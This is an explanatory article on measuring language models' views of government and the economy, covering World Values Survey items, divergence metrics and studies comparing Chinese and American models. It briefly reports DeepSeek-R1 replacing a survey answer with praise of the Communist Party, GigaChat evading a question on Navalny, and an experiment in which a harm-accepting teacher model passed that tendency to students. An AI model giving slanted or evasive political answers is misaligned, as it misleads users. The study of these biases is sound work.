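# Do language models from different countries and corpora differ on trust in government and economic development?

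## What it means for a language model to have an opinion on government or the economy

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. People use them, mostly through chat services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to answer questions on almost any subject, including political questions such as whether a government deserves trust, whether the state should own industry, and whether growth matters more than clean air. Models differ in their answers, and the differences may have to do with the country of the company or institute that built the model (model origin), the text it learned from (training corpus), or the language of the question (prompt language). In the first half of the 2020s, researchers began to measure these differences, often with questionnaires that social scientists had written for people.

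### Counting answers

When researchers write that a model "trusts the government", they are describing how often it gave particular answers. Its answers can vary because at each step the model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If researchers ask the same question a hundred times, the model may answer "a great deal" sixty times and "quite a lot" forty times, and they report those shares. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they can read the probabilities of the answer options directly instead of repeating the question. Neither method shows that the model holds a belief about any government, but researchers can compare models' answers without showing that.

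The shares have a margin of error. With a hundred runs, a share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The shares also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model's words are chosen. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so a model that would otherwise split 60/40 gives the same answer every time. Rewording the question or reordering the options can also change the shares.

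A percentage from a model also means something different from a percentage in an opinion poll. If 34 per cent of Americans express confidence in their government, the figure reflects differences of opinion between people. If a model expresses confidence in 34 runs out of a hundred, a single program produced all the answers, and the variation comes from its own probabilities. Researchers often compare the two figures, which is reasonable, but a model whose answers vary very little can come close to a country's average without reflecting the range of opinion in its population.

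### The World Values Survey

Many of the questions come from the World Values Survey, which has studied values and attitudes around the world in repeated waves since 1981. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the survey as its human baseline for model outputs and counts 153,716 respondents in 80 countries for the seventh wave. The study's stated reason is that survey researchers have tested these items for reliability and validity over decades, which nobody has done for questions newly written for machines.

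To measure confidence, interviewers read out a list of 26 organisations, from churches and the armed forces to the World Bank, and ask people "how much confidence you have in them". The answers are "a great deal" (coded 1), "quite a lot" (2), "not very much" (3) and "none at all" (4). The government is item Q71; parliament, political parties, the courts, the civil service, banks and major companies are separate items. Since a low number means high confidence, some researchers reverse the scale first, as *When Clear Skies Cloud Trust* (2025) did in a study of sunlight and confidence in government.

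The survey item on trust reads only "The government". A respondent in Ohio or Sichuan knows which government that means, but a model doesn't live in any country. Researchers therefore have to name a country, tell the model to answer as a citizen of one, or leave the country unspecified and accept that they do not know which government the answer concerns.

The items on economic values are mostly pairs of opposed statements, with a scale from 1 to 10 between them.

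| Item | Left end | Right end | End that favours the state or distrusts the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q106, income equality | 1: "Incomes should be made more equal" | 10: "There should be greater incentives for individual effort" | 1 |
| Q107, ownership | 1: "Private ownership of business and industry should be increased" | 10: "Government ownership of business and industry should be increased" | 10 |
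| Q108, responsibility | 1: "Government should take more responsibility to ensure that everyone is provided for" | 10: "People should take more responsibility to provide for themselves" | 1 |
| Q109, competition | 1: "Competition is good" | 10: "Competition is harmful" | 10 |

The direction of the scale changes from row to row. Someone who always favours the state would answer 1, 10, 1, 10, which averages 5.5 and looks moderate. Analysts therefore have to reverse two of the items before combining them. After that reversal, a model that tends to output high numbers whatever the statement would also look moderate, so the answers to individual items are more informative than the total.

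In a separate item on growth, Q111, respondents choose between two statements. One is "Protecting the environment should be given priority", even if growth slows and some jobs are lost. The other puts growth and new jobs first, even at some cost to the environment. Interviewers also ask which aim the country should put first over the next ten years. The options are "A high level of economic growth", strong defence, more say for people at work and in their communities, and more beautiful cities and countryside. These items measure people's priorities, not their views of a particular country's record of development.

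### What people in China and the United States told interviewers

King's College London's *Trust in trouble?* (2023) adds together the two favourable answers, "a great deal" and "quite a lot", for 24 countries. The Chinese interviews date from 2018 and the American ones from 2017.

| Institution | China, % confident | United States, % confident |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 95 | 34 |
| Parliament or Congress | 93 | 15 |
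| Political parties | 91 | 11 |
| Civil service | 87 | 42 |
| Courts | 86 | 58 |
| Police | 85 | 69 |
| Press | 68 | 30 |

The two publics differ by 80 points on political parties but only 16 on the police, which is a good reason not to combine all the items into one score for "institutional trust". Analysts at King's College London add that many respondents were probably judging the government of the day rather than government as an institution, so the baseline can become outdated. Answers a model gives in 2026 about a current administration would be compared with opinions about the administrations of 2017 and 2018. New figures will take time because the eighth wave of the survey began in January 2024 and should run into 2026, according to the Institute for Social Research's *World Values Survey (WVS)* page.

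The World Values Survey (2024) catalogue entry lists the United States answers to Q71: 7.3 per cent "a great deal", 23.5 "quite a lot", 38 "not very much" and 30.5 "none at all". The first two add up to 31 per cent rather than the published 34, presumably because the catalogue counts are unweighted and the published figure is weighted to match the population. Only 17 of 2,596 people gave no usable answer.

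Researchers have long disagreed about how far to take the Chinese 95 per cent at face value. People under authoritarian rule may fear the consequences of a critical answer, or may think it improper to give one to a stranger. Political scientists try to get round this with list experiments. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) uses one from a 2015 national survey. Interviewers asked one random group how many of four kinds of people they trusted: doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers. A second group heard the same list with county or district officials added. Nobody had to say which ones they trusted. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of 23.4 per cent for the share who trust officials. In a 2014 survey with a direct question about trust, 37.8 per cent rated such officials 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

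That 14-point gap is a rough measure because it comes from two surveys with different question formats. It also concerns local officials, whom Chinese respondents consistently trust less than the central government. For the central government and national leaders, estimates of the overstatement from list experiments range from about 4 to 28 points. List experiments can also be biased. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) first estimated that the Russian president was 10 to 20 points less popular than polls showed. They then ran placebo lists and found that the format itself probably lowers such estimates. On balance, they thought the polls were about right.

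Other evidence on candour in China is mixed. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) looks for people who stay silent by comparing the rate of "don't know" and "no answer" on questions about the regime with the rate on harmless political questions. It also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that the survey was linked to the Communist Party. Confidence also varied in the 2018 interviews, where about 61 per cent of respondents expressed confidence in elections, far below the figure for the government (World Values Survey, 2023, again in raw counts).

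If the largest published correction is right, 95 per cent becomes about 67, which is still roughly twice the American figure. The two publics would therefore still differ, though the size of the difference is uncertain. The uncorrected number may even be more suitable for a comparison with language models, because a model also learns from what people were willing to put in writing.

### Three ways to draw out an opinion

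The easiest method is to ask the model fixed-choice questions, as a survey does. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, put survey items to five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. Each prompt gave the question, the list of options and an unfinished first-person sentence ending "my answer would be", which the model completed. They used the same format for all five models so that no difference between them could come from the phrasing. The answers are easy to count and compare with human data.

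A prompt that demands one of four options also pushes a model to pick one even where, in ordinary use, it would have declined or set out several views. In the human survey, interviewers never read out "don't know", but they record it when a respondent volunteers it. If the model declines anyway, the researcher must either drop the run or report a refusal rate, the share of questions that go unanswered. Dropping runs can mislead badly, because a model that refuses the hostile questions and answers the friendly ones will look well disposed.

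Free-text answers are closer to what users see. The researcher asks an open question, such as how well a government has managed its economy, and the reply is rated for favourability, meaning how positively it portrays its subject. People can rate the replies, but when there are thousands, another language model, called a model judge, usually does it. The judge may itself be biased. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM to decide whether survey answers violated human-rights charters, and found the judgements 91 per cent accurate when they checked by hand. That is respectable, but all three judges were also among the models being tested, and a 9 per cent error rate matters a good deal when the difference of interest is a few points.

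The third approach infers a model's opinion from a pattern over many choices. The researcher might ask the model to divide an imaginary development budget between a state bank and private lenders, choose which of two politicians to put forward for an award, or write a reference for each of two governments. Such tasks get past the stock disclaimer that an AI has no political views, but they measure opinion less directly, since a model might favour the state bank because the task mentioned rural roads rather than because it trusts government.

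Different methods of measuring a model's opinion can give different results. For example, a model can pick the middle option on every survey item and still write more favorably about one government than another.

### Putting a number on the gap

Take two imaginary models and the four-point confidence item, where 1 is "a great deal". Model A answers 60/40/0/0 per cent. Model B answers 10/50/30/10. The simplest comparison uses the means:

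- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- B: 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4

On average, B's answers express less confidence by one full step of the scale. But two models can have the same mean without ever giving the same answer. For example, if one splits evenly between 1 and 4 and the other splits evenly between 2 and 3, both have a mean of 2.5.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two models' whole distributions of answers. For each answer, it averages the two models' shares to get a midpoint. For each model, it then multiplies each share by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the midpoint, and adds up the results (a share of zero contributes nothing). The divergence is the average of the two sums.

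| Answer | A | B | M | A × log₂(A/M) | B × log₂(B/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.467 | −0.181 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.068 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Sum | | | | 0.399 | 0.295 |

The average of 0.399 and 0.295 is about 0.35 bits. The scale runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for models that never give the same answer. If a fair coin decides which model answers, a person who sees a single answer gets, on average, 0.35 of the one bit of information needed to identify the model.

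The divergence does not depend on the order of the options. A model that always answers 1 is one bit from both a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 4. A comparison should therefore report means alongside divergences.

Studies that compare answers to many questions at once often use cosine similarity. It treats each list of answers as an arrow in a space with one dimension per question, and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles.

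*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare models with human respondents because its questionnaires are about the relative importance of values, such as equality versus loyalty. The paper also warns that a habit of rating everything high or low distorts the result. Ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6 have a similarity of exactly 1. Adding three points to every rating in the first list gives 4, 5, 6, which has a similarity of 0.97 to the original, though the order of the items and the gaps between them are unchanged.

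### A difference is not yet a bias

Nothing so far makes A or B biased. A bias is a deviation from something, and the researcher has to say from what.

One possible standard for judging bias is the opinion of a population. Measured against the American answers of 2017, using raw counts and leaving out the few non-answers, model A differs by 0.53 bits and model B by 0.08, so B is much closer. A is closer to the Chinese public: 95 per cent of Chinese answers fall in the two favourable categories, compared with all of A's and 60 per cent of B's. Calling A biased on this evidence therefore means treating American opinion as the norm. Another standard, equal treatment, needs no reference population. The researcher asks the same question about two governments and looks for an unexplained gap between the answers, though some gap may be justified because governments differ. For questions of fact,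 such as how fast an economy grew, the standard can be the factual record, but the record cannot settle whether incomes should be more equal.

Standards can also conflict. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely models matched the answers of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and whether the models' answers breached human-rights charters. BLOOM and Qwen matched the Western pattern less well, which is an advantage if the concern is Western bias. But they were also 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. The right standard depends on how the model is used. A company that uses a model to stand in for Chinese survey respondents needs it to answer as they would, while a student who asks about two governments is probably better served by a model that treats both even-handedly.

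### Where a gap could come from

Developers build a model in stages, and political content can enter at each of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the words of its corpus. After this stage, it continues a question about the government much as the documents in that corpus did. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers supply examples of good replies, people or other models rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. This stage produces chatbots' politeness, many of their refusals, and much of their tendency to present both sides of political topics.

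A third layer can be added after training. A company that serves a model to the public can put hidden instructions in front of every question and run filters that block a question or replace an answer. Someone who downloads the open-weight version gets the results of both training stages without the company's filters. The same model may therefore answer a question when run on a laptop but refuse it in its maker's app, so researchers have to state which version they tested.

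A Chinese and an American model may give different answers about the government for several reasons. The Chinese model may have been trained on more Chinese text, including more from state media. The prompt language may also differ. This is a property of the question rather than the model, but its effect overlaps with that of the corpus, since a question in Chinese probably draws more on what the model learned from Chinese documents. Post-training may differ because the developers wrote different guidelines or hired different raters. Legal rules, such as China's rules for AI services, can affect both the corpus and post-training. A developer can comply by cleaning the corpus, training the model to refuse or filtering its output, and the answer alone doesn't show which method the developer used.

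Two models can give similar answers despite having different corpora if one was trained on the other's outputs. A developer short of good examples can collect a stronger model's answers and train on them, and the new model may acquire the stronger model's political tendencies along with its skills. A Chinese model trained on the outputs of American chatbots could therefore answer like them, even if the rest of its corpus was very different from theirs.

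Some comparisons separate these causes better than others. Asking one model the same question in two languages varies only the language and holds the corpus and training fixed. Testing a model before and after post-training isolates the effect of that stage, provided the developer has released both versions. Researchers can isolate the effect of the corpus by training copies of one model on different documents and comparing their answers. The most common design compares an American model with a Chinese one in a single language, which holds only the language fixed.

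## Twenty Chinese and American models answer the same values survey

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of a language model's answers with those of national populations. It tested a single American model, a chat model built by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, which they called GlobalOpinionQA, from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the answers were still not closest to those of people who speak these languages. Even the closest match could be poor. On a question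 about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. Most of the model's pretraining text was in English, and most of the people who rated its answers in post-training were North Americans, so a model made elsewhere might have answered differently.

In a small comparison reviewed in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Xuelin Liu and colleagues (2024) found individualist values in GPT-3.5 and Gemini and collectivist values in two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie. Their only human sample was 30 Chinese university students. *Made-in China*, published in December 2025 by researchers working mainly in Hong Kong, is a much larger test and reached the opposite result.

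### How the comparison worked

The researchers chose ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot, and ten from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The newest models date from mid-2025. Each model answered two questionnaires. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, has 36 statements covering six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. The second consists of 19 items on ethical norms from the World Values Survey. Respondents rate how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

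Every model answered in English and in Chinese under three personas set by the instructions: American, Chinese, and no stated nationality. The researchers averaged 20 runs in each of the six conditions. The human data came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the World Values Survey, and 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents to the moral questionnaire.

The researchers first rescaled each set of ratings to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a general tendency to rate high or low would not distort the cosine similarities. After this rescaling, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation coefficient.

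### What the regression found

The result is a similarity score for each pairing of a respondent with a model. The researchers then fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much the score depends on the respondent's nationality, on the model's origin, and on the combination of the two:

similarity = b₀ + b₁N + b₂M + b₃NM

Here N is +0.5 for a Chinese respondent and −0.5 for an American one, and M is +0.5 for a Chinese model and −0.5 for an American one. The coefficient b₁ gives the average difference between similarity to Chinese respondents and similarity to Americans, and b₃ (the interaction) gives the change in that difference from American to Chinese models. On the survey items b₁ was about −0.30 and b₃ about 0.03. For any one model the difference is b₁ + b₃M, which gives:

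- American models: −0.30 − 0.015 = −0.315
- Chinese models: −0.30 + 0.015 = −0.285

Both groups of models answered much more like Americans than like Chinese respondents, and Chinese origin reduced the gap by about a tenth. On the moral questionnaire, the models again resembled Americans more (coefficient about −0.175), and origin made no detectable difference.

The interaction of 0.03 is statistically significant, but the test probably overstates its certainty. The plain linear regression treats more than 77,000 respondent-model pairs as independent, although origin varies across only 15 models. The much larger effect of −0.30 doesn't depend on that assumption, since every model's answers leaned the same way.

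The results cover 15 of the 20 models because five refused at least one survey item, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 runs. The researchers left out Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5, which leaves eight Chinese and seven American models. When the instructions assigned a nationality, they left out only DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B. Models from both countries refused, so refusals probably don't explain the lean towards American answers, though the averages are a poor guide to the most cautious models.

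Prompt language and persona both had more influence than origin. On the survey items, similarity was 0.042 higher when the prompt language matched the respondent's nationality, 0.038 higher when the persona matched, and only 0.008 higher when the model's origin matched. By these figures, switching from an American model with an American persona, questioned in English, to a Chinese model with a Chinese persona, questioned in Chinese, would raise similarity to Chinese respondents by about 0.09 and lower similarity to Americans by about as much. The answers would still resemble the American ones more. The researchers also measured the gap of 0.30 with language already matched, comparing Chinese respondents with answers in Chinese and Americans with answers in English.

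### Divorce and homosexuality are not economic policy

To see where the American lean came from, the researchers removed one survey item at a time and recalculated the similarities. The four items that contributed most were homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex, and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. The models and the American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and false benefit claims as less justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the reverse of what their origin would suggest.

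Of the 19 items, only the one on benefits involves the state, and it concerns honesty in claiming them. None covers confidence in the government, income equality, private ownership, competition or growth, so the result doesn't show whether Chinese and American models differ on those subjects. A model whose answers accept divorce may express trust or distrust in the government, just as a person who accepts divorce may. Models from the two countries do differ in how they describe political figures.

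The moral questionnaire is slightly more relevant to trust in government, because its authority statements concern deference to legitimate authorities. The models leaned further toward American respondents when the researchers removed either these statements or the loyalty statements. The lean came from the care statements, which models and Americans rated far higher than Chinese respondents did. This is weak evidence about trust in government, since deferring to authority in general is different from having confidence in a particular government, but it is a reason not to extend the finding on personal morality to politics. The researchers could run the same comparison on the survey's question about confidence in government, which Chinese respondents did answer.

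A broader set of questions gives a similar overall picture. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, kept 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, which covers politics and religion as well as ethics. They asked each model to write out percentages for the answer options, and scored how far those percentages would have to move along the scale to match a country's real answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, its best match, and 0.817 for China. The scores for China show no advantage for Chinese models:

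| Model | Origin | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese | Chinese questions and persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | China | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.863 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.795 | 0.847 | 0.873 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.817 | 0.850 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3 | United States | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.855 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.898 |

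GPT-5 matched Chinese respondents best in all three columns. Asking in Chinese improved every model's match. It did not do so in the experiment by Durmus and colleagues, who used an older model and read its answer probabilities directly. A model that writes out percentages may also be estimating what people think rather than giving its own answer.

An average over 144 questions can hide a large difference on a few. If a model's score fell by 0.5 on each of five questions about government, its average would fall by less than 0.02.

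### Predicting Chinese opinion on markets and the state

*Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included economic questions, but it tested how well models predict people's opinions. The researchers described a real survey respondent to the model (by gender, age, education and income for the Chinese respondents), had it choose that person's answer, and counted how often it was right. The American respondents came from a 2020 national election study. The 2,000 Chinese respondents were a random sample from Zuobiao, an online survey of political ideology with over 470,000 participants.

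Three of the Chinese items concern the economy or the state: "The minimum wage should be set by the state", "The state has an obligation to provide foreign aid", and "A rich person deserves better medical services", which stands for attitudes to capitalism. On the minimum wage, DeepSeek-V3 did not differ notably from Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. On foreign aid it was ahead by 0.01. The only large difference was on medical services for the rich, where the percentages of correct predictions were as follows (the last column for Llama and GPT-4o is calculated from the income groups):

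| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 55 | 57 | 42 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 54 | 50 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 11 | 57 | 27 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 42 | 50 | 30 |

The two Chinese models' apparent advantage in predicting Chinese opinion is doubtful for low-income respondents. Qwen2.5 gave the same answer for 99.89 per cent of them, whatever else the prompt said about them, and that answer happened to be a common one. The other three models did worse on this group than random guessing among the four options (about 25 per cent accuracy). DeepSeek-V3 therefore misjudged poorer Chinese people in the same way as two American models. Chinese prompts raised accuracy on this item for most models but did not consistently raise it elsewhere.

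The study also included DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It gave no usable answer for 1,618 of the 2,000 Chinese respondents on medical services and for 1,301 on foreign aid. Many of its replies ran past the length limit, including on the American questions. Others seem to reflect political training. In one reply on foreign aid, the model chose none of the options and wrote that the Communist Party and the Chinese government "have always put the people first". Qi and colleagues had to count this reply as invalid, and they dropped the model from the main comparison. The statement is more favourable to the government than any of the available answers. A fixed-choice test can therefore miss the replies that most clearly show a model's origin, including refusals to answer questions about Chinese politics.

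### Shared text and similar post-training

Companies rarely publish their training data, so explanations for the similarity between Chinese and American models are partly guesswork. The simplest is that the models learned from much of the same text. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* cites an estimate that about half of the text on the web is in English, so developers in either country who need as much text as possible will use a lot of English. If English-language writing is more accepting of divorce and homosexuality than Chinese respondents are, models from both countries could pick up that attitude in pretraining.

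The researchers suspect that post-training for harmlessness also made the models' answers on the moral questionnaire more American. Developers commonly train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the care statements measure something close to avoiding harm. This training explains less about the models' answers on casual sex, unless the developers' idea of harm is a liberal one.

Post-training can amplify a small imbalance in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on American survey questions with answers from two opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in controlled proportions. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more one-sided than the training data under all five sequences of training methods. However, Durmus and colleagues found some evidence against a large role for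 post-training. They varied the amount of training on human ratings and found no strong effect on which countries their model resembled. They tested only one family of models, but the result fits better with an influence from pretraining.

### Distillation

A Chinese model could also have learned American answers directly by training on an American model's outputs, a process called distillation. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* raises this possibility and mentions reports that DeepSeek's model sometimes identified itself as GPT-4.

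Two experiments from October 2026 show that values can pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the training data contains no opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues made pairs of teachers that leaned towards opposite groups in the survey. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard sets: sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, exam questions, and school mathematics. They then trained small models on these answers alone and gave them the opinion survey. In every combination of teacher, question set and student, the students of opposed teachers differed in the expected direction. The effect was weakest in the only Chinese student model, a small Qwen.

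Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing and one less willing to accept harm to people for a business goal. These teachers answered the same science and mathematics questions, and student models learned only from the correct answers. When later tested on business decisions, a smaller Qwen student avoided harm in 59 per cent of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one. A student from IBM's Granite family showed a similar gap (52 against 28 per cent), so the tendency can pass between model families, but Granite students hardly differed when their teachers were built on a Mistral model.

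In both experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher models strong tendencies and then trained small student models. Distillation could therefore produce the similarity, but nobody has shown that it did in the Chinese models in the survey.

How much Chinese companies distil American models is politically disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Defense One (2026) reported, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee. In September, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, three US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024.

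China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The reply disputes how the United States describes the practice more than whether it happens. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

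These accusations are mainly about copied capabilities, but one official statement also connects distillation to values. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned that distillation can strip away safeguards meant to keep a model's output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". By his account, a Chinese model distilled from an American one would lose part of the American model's political training, whereas the two experiments suggest that it could keep some of it. Both could happen, since a company can collect the American model's answers and then add its own post-training.

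The alleged campaigns came too late to explain the answers of Baichuan2 and Yi-34B, two Chinese models in the values survey that also leaned towards the American respondents. Both came out in 2023, a year or more before the period that the American agencies describe. Their developers could have trained on ChatGPT answers already circulating online, but shared web text would explain the similarity without any distillation. Shared web text would also explain why the American models answered like Americans, which distillation cannot.

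## Nineteen models describe 3,991 political figures

The values survey covered divorce and euthanasia but not governments or political leaders. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) found that models' portrayals of political figures differed visibly by the models' origin. In November and December 2024, the team, mostly from Ghent University in Belgium, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 people in up to six languages. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2.5, are therefore at least two years old.

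### Describing first, rating afterwards

The researchers avoided a questionnaire partly because fixed-choice answers are sensitive to wording and unlike what users normally read. A questionnaire also measures only the disagreements its designers chose to ask about, and a left–right scale made for American parties could miss how a Chinese model differs from a Saudi one.

They began instead with a request any user might make, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", the former American intelligence contractor who leaked documents on mass surveillance in 2013. Claude wrote a short biography, which noted that some people see Snowden as a hero and others as a traitor. The researchers then opened a new conversation with the same model, presented the biography as something "someone wrote", and asked what its writer probably thought of Snowden. Claude had to choose one of five answers, from "very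 negative" to "very positive", and chose "neutral".

The researchers chose this procedure after testing different prompts on 200 figures at a time. Models often refused to give a moral evaluation of the person. Asking for the rating in a new conversation reduced refusals, apparently because the model treated the text as someone else's. The researchers kept the version with the fewest unusable answers, which may not be the one with the most accurate ratings.

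Even so, the researchers had to discard many of the 307,307 descriptions with ratings that they collected. They removed 14 per cent because the model had refused or its description did not match the person's Wikipedia summary, and further checks left 257,417, covering 3,978 people. The discarded replies included one from GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, which replied that it would rather change the subject when asked to rate a text about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Dropping such replies can distort the averages, as refusals can in a survey.

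### From people to policies

The figures came from Pantheon, a database of notable people in Wikipedia. All were born after 1850, lived beyond 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. More than half were politicians or military personnel. The researchers accepted less famous people if their occupation was political, but anyone famous enough could qualify, including the footballer Romelu Lukaku.

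To link each person to political ideas, the researchers adapted the categories of the Manifesto Project, which political scientists use to classify statements in party manifestos. The resulting 61 tags for individuals include new ones for attitudes to China and Russia. The researchers used GPT-4 to label whether each tag applied to each person, based on the person's English Wikipedia summary.

A tag may not show why a model describes someone favourably. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, GPT-4 tagged Snowden as a supporter of human rights and a critic of the United States, but also as positive towards Russia, presumably because Russia gave him asylum and citizenship. A model that praises him as a whistleblower therefore raises its average for pro-Russian figures. Similarly, for the economic tags, a favourable description of a leader who nationalised an oil industry may reflect approval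 of national independence rather than of state ownership.

The researchers spot-checked the tags but did not have people check them systematically. Every model's ratings went through the same tags, so a wrong tag cannot create a difference between two models, but it can make a difference over human rights look like one over Russia.

### How the averages become a map

The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 ("very negative") to 1 ("very positive") in steps of 0.25. For each of 77 combinations of model and language, they averaged the ratings of figures who shared a tag, which gave 61 averages per combination.

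Some combinations gave higher ratings to almost everyone. Ratings were highest on average in Arabic and Chinese and lowest in Russian. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted general tendencies from the averages. Here is how that works with two imaginary models and two tags:

| | Free market | Nationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, average rating | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Model B, average rating | 0.60 | 0.60 |
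| Model A, adjusted | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Model B, adjusted | −0.025 | +0.025 |

The adjustment subtracts the model's average and the tag's average from each rating, then adds back the overall average. For model B and nationalisation, this gives 0.60 − 0.60 − 0.65 + 0.675 = 0.025. Model B therefore appears relatively favourable to supporters of nationalisation, although it rated them lower than model A did. The study's results by language and by region are all relative in this way.

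After the adjustment, each combination of model and language is a point in a space with 61 dimensions, one per tag. Principal component analysis reduces these to two dimensions that can be plotted. The first is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread. A point's position along each direction is a weighted sum of its 61 tag scores. The first direction accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variance and the second for 11.3 per cent, so a map of the two leaves out about a third.

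The researchers had to interpret the weights that the analysis produced. They read the first axis as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Google's Gemini was far towards the progressive end, as was the German model Teuken when prompted in French or Spanish. Jais and Silma, two models made for Arabic speakers, were at the opposite extreme. The second axis ran from criticism of China to support for a "multipolar, free-market world order".

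A model's place on the map is a poor guide to its economic leanings, because neither axis runs from free markets to state control. On the second axis, support for free markets is at the opposite end from criticism of China. The individual tags are more useful for judging those leanings.

### Tags about the state and the economy

The table lists the groups for which Buyl and colleagues reported relatively favourable ratings. A dash means that they singled out no group.

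| Tag | What it covers | Prompt language | Model origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | More power for central government | Russian | Arab countries |
| Nationalisation | State ownership of industry | Russian | Russia |
| Economic control | Direct government control of the economy | Russian | – |
| Free market | Free enterprise and private property | Arabic | – |
| Supply-side economics | Tax and other incentives for business | Chinese | – |
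| Anti-growth | Opposition to harmful growth | English, French, Spanish | – |

Models treated figures associated with state power over the economy most favourably when prompted in Russian, and figures associated with incentives for business most favourably when prompted in Chinese. A simple contrast between Chinese socialism and Western capitalism would hardly predict the Chinese result. Western models gave relatively low ratings to supporters of nationalisation.

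Chinese models as a group did not stand out on any of these tags, but they treated China's critics more harshly than other models did. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) writes that Chinese models were also more likely to favour figures associated with economic control. The published regional results don't show this for the group, although one Chinese model, Baidu's, did rate such figures relatively well.

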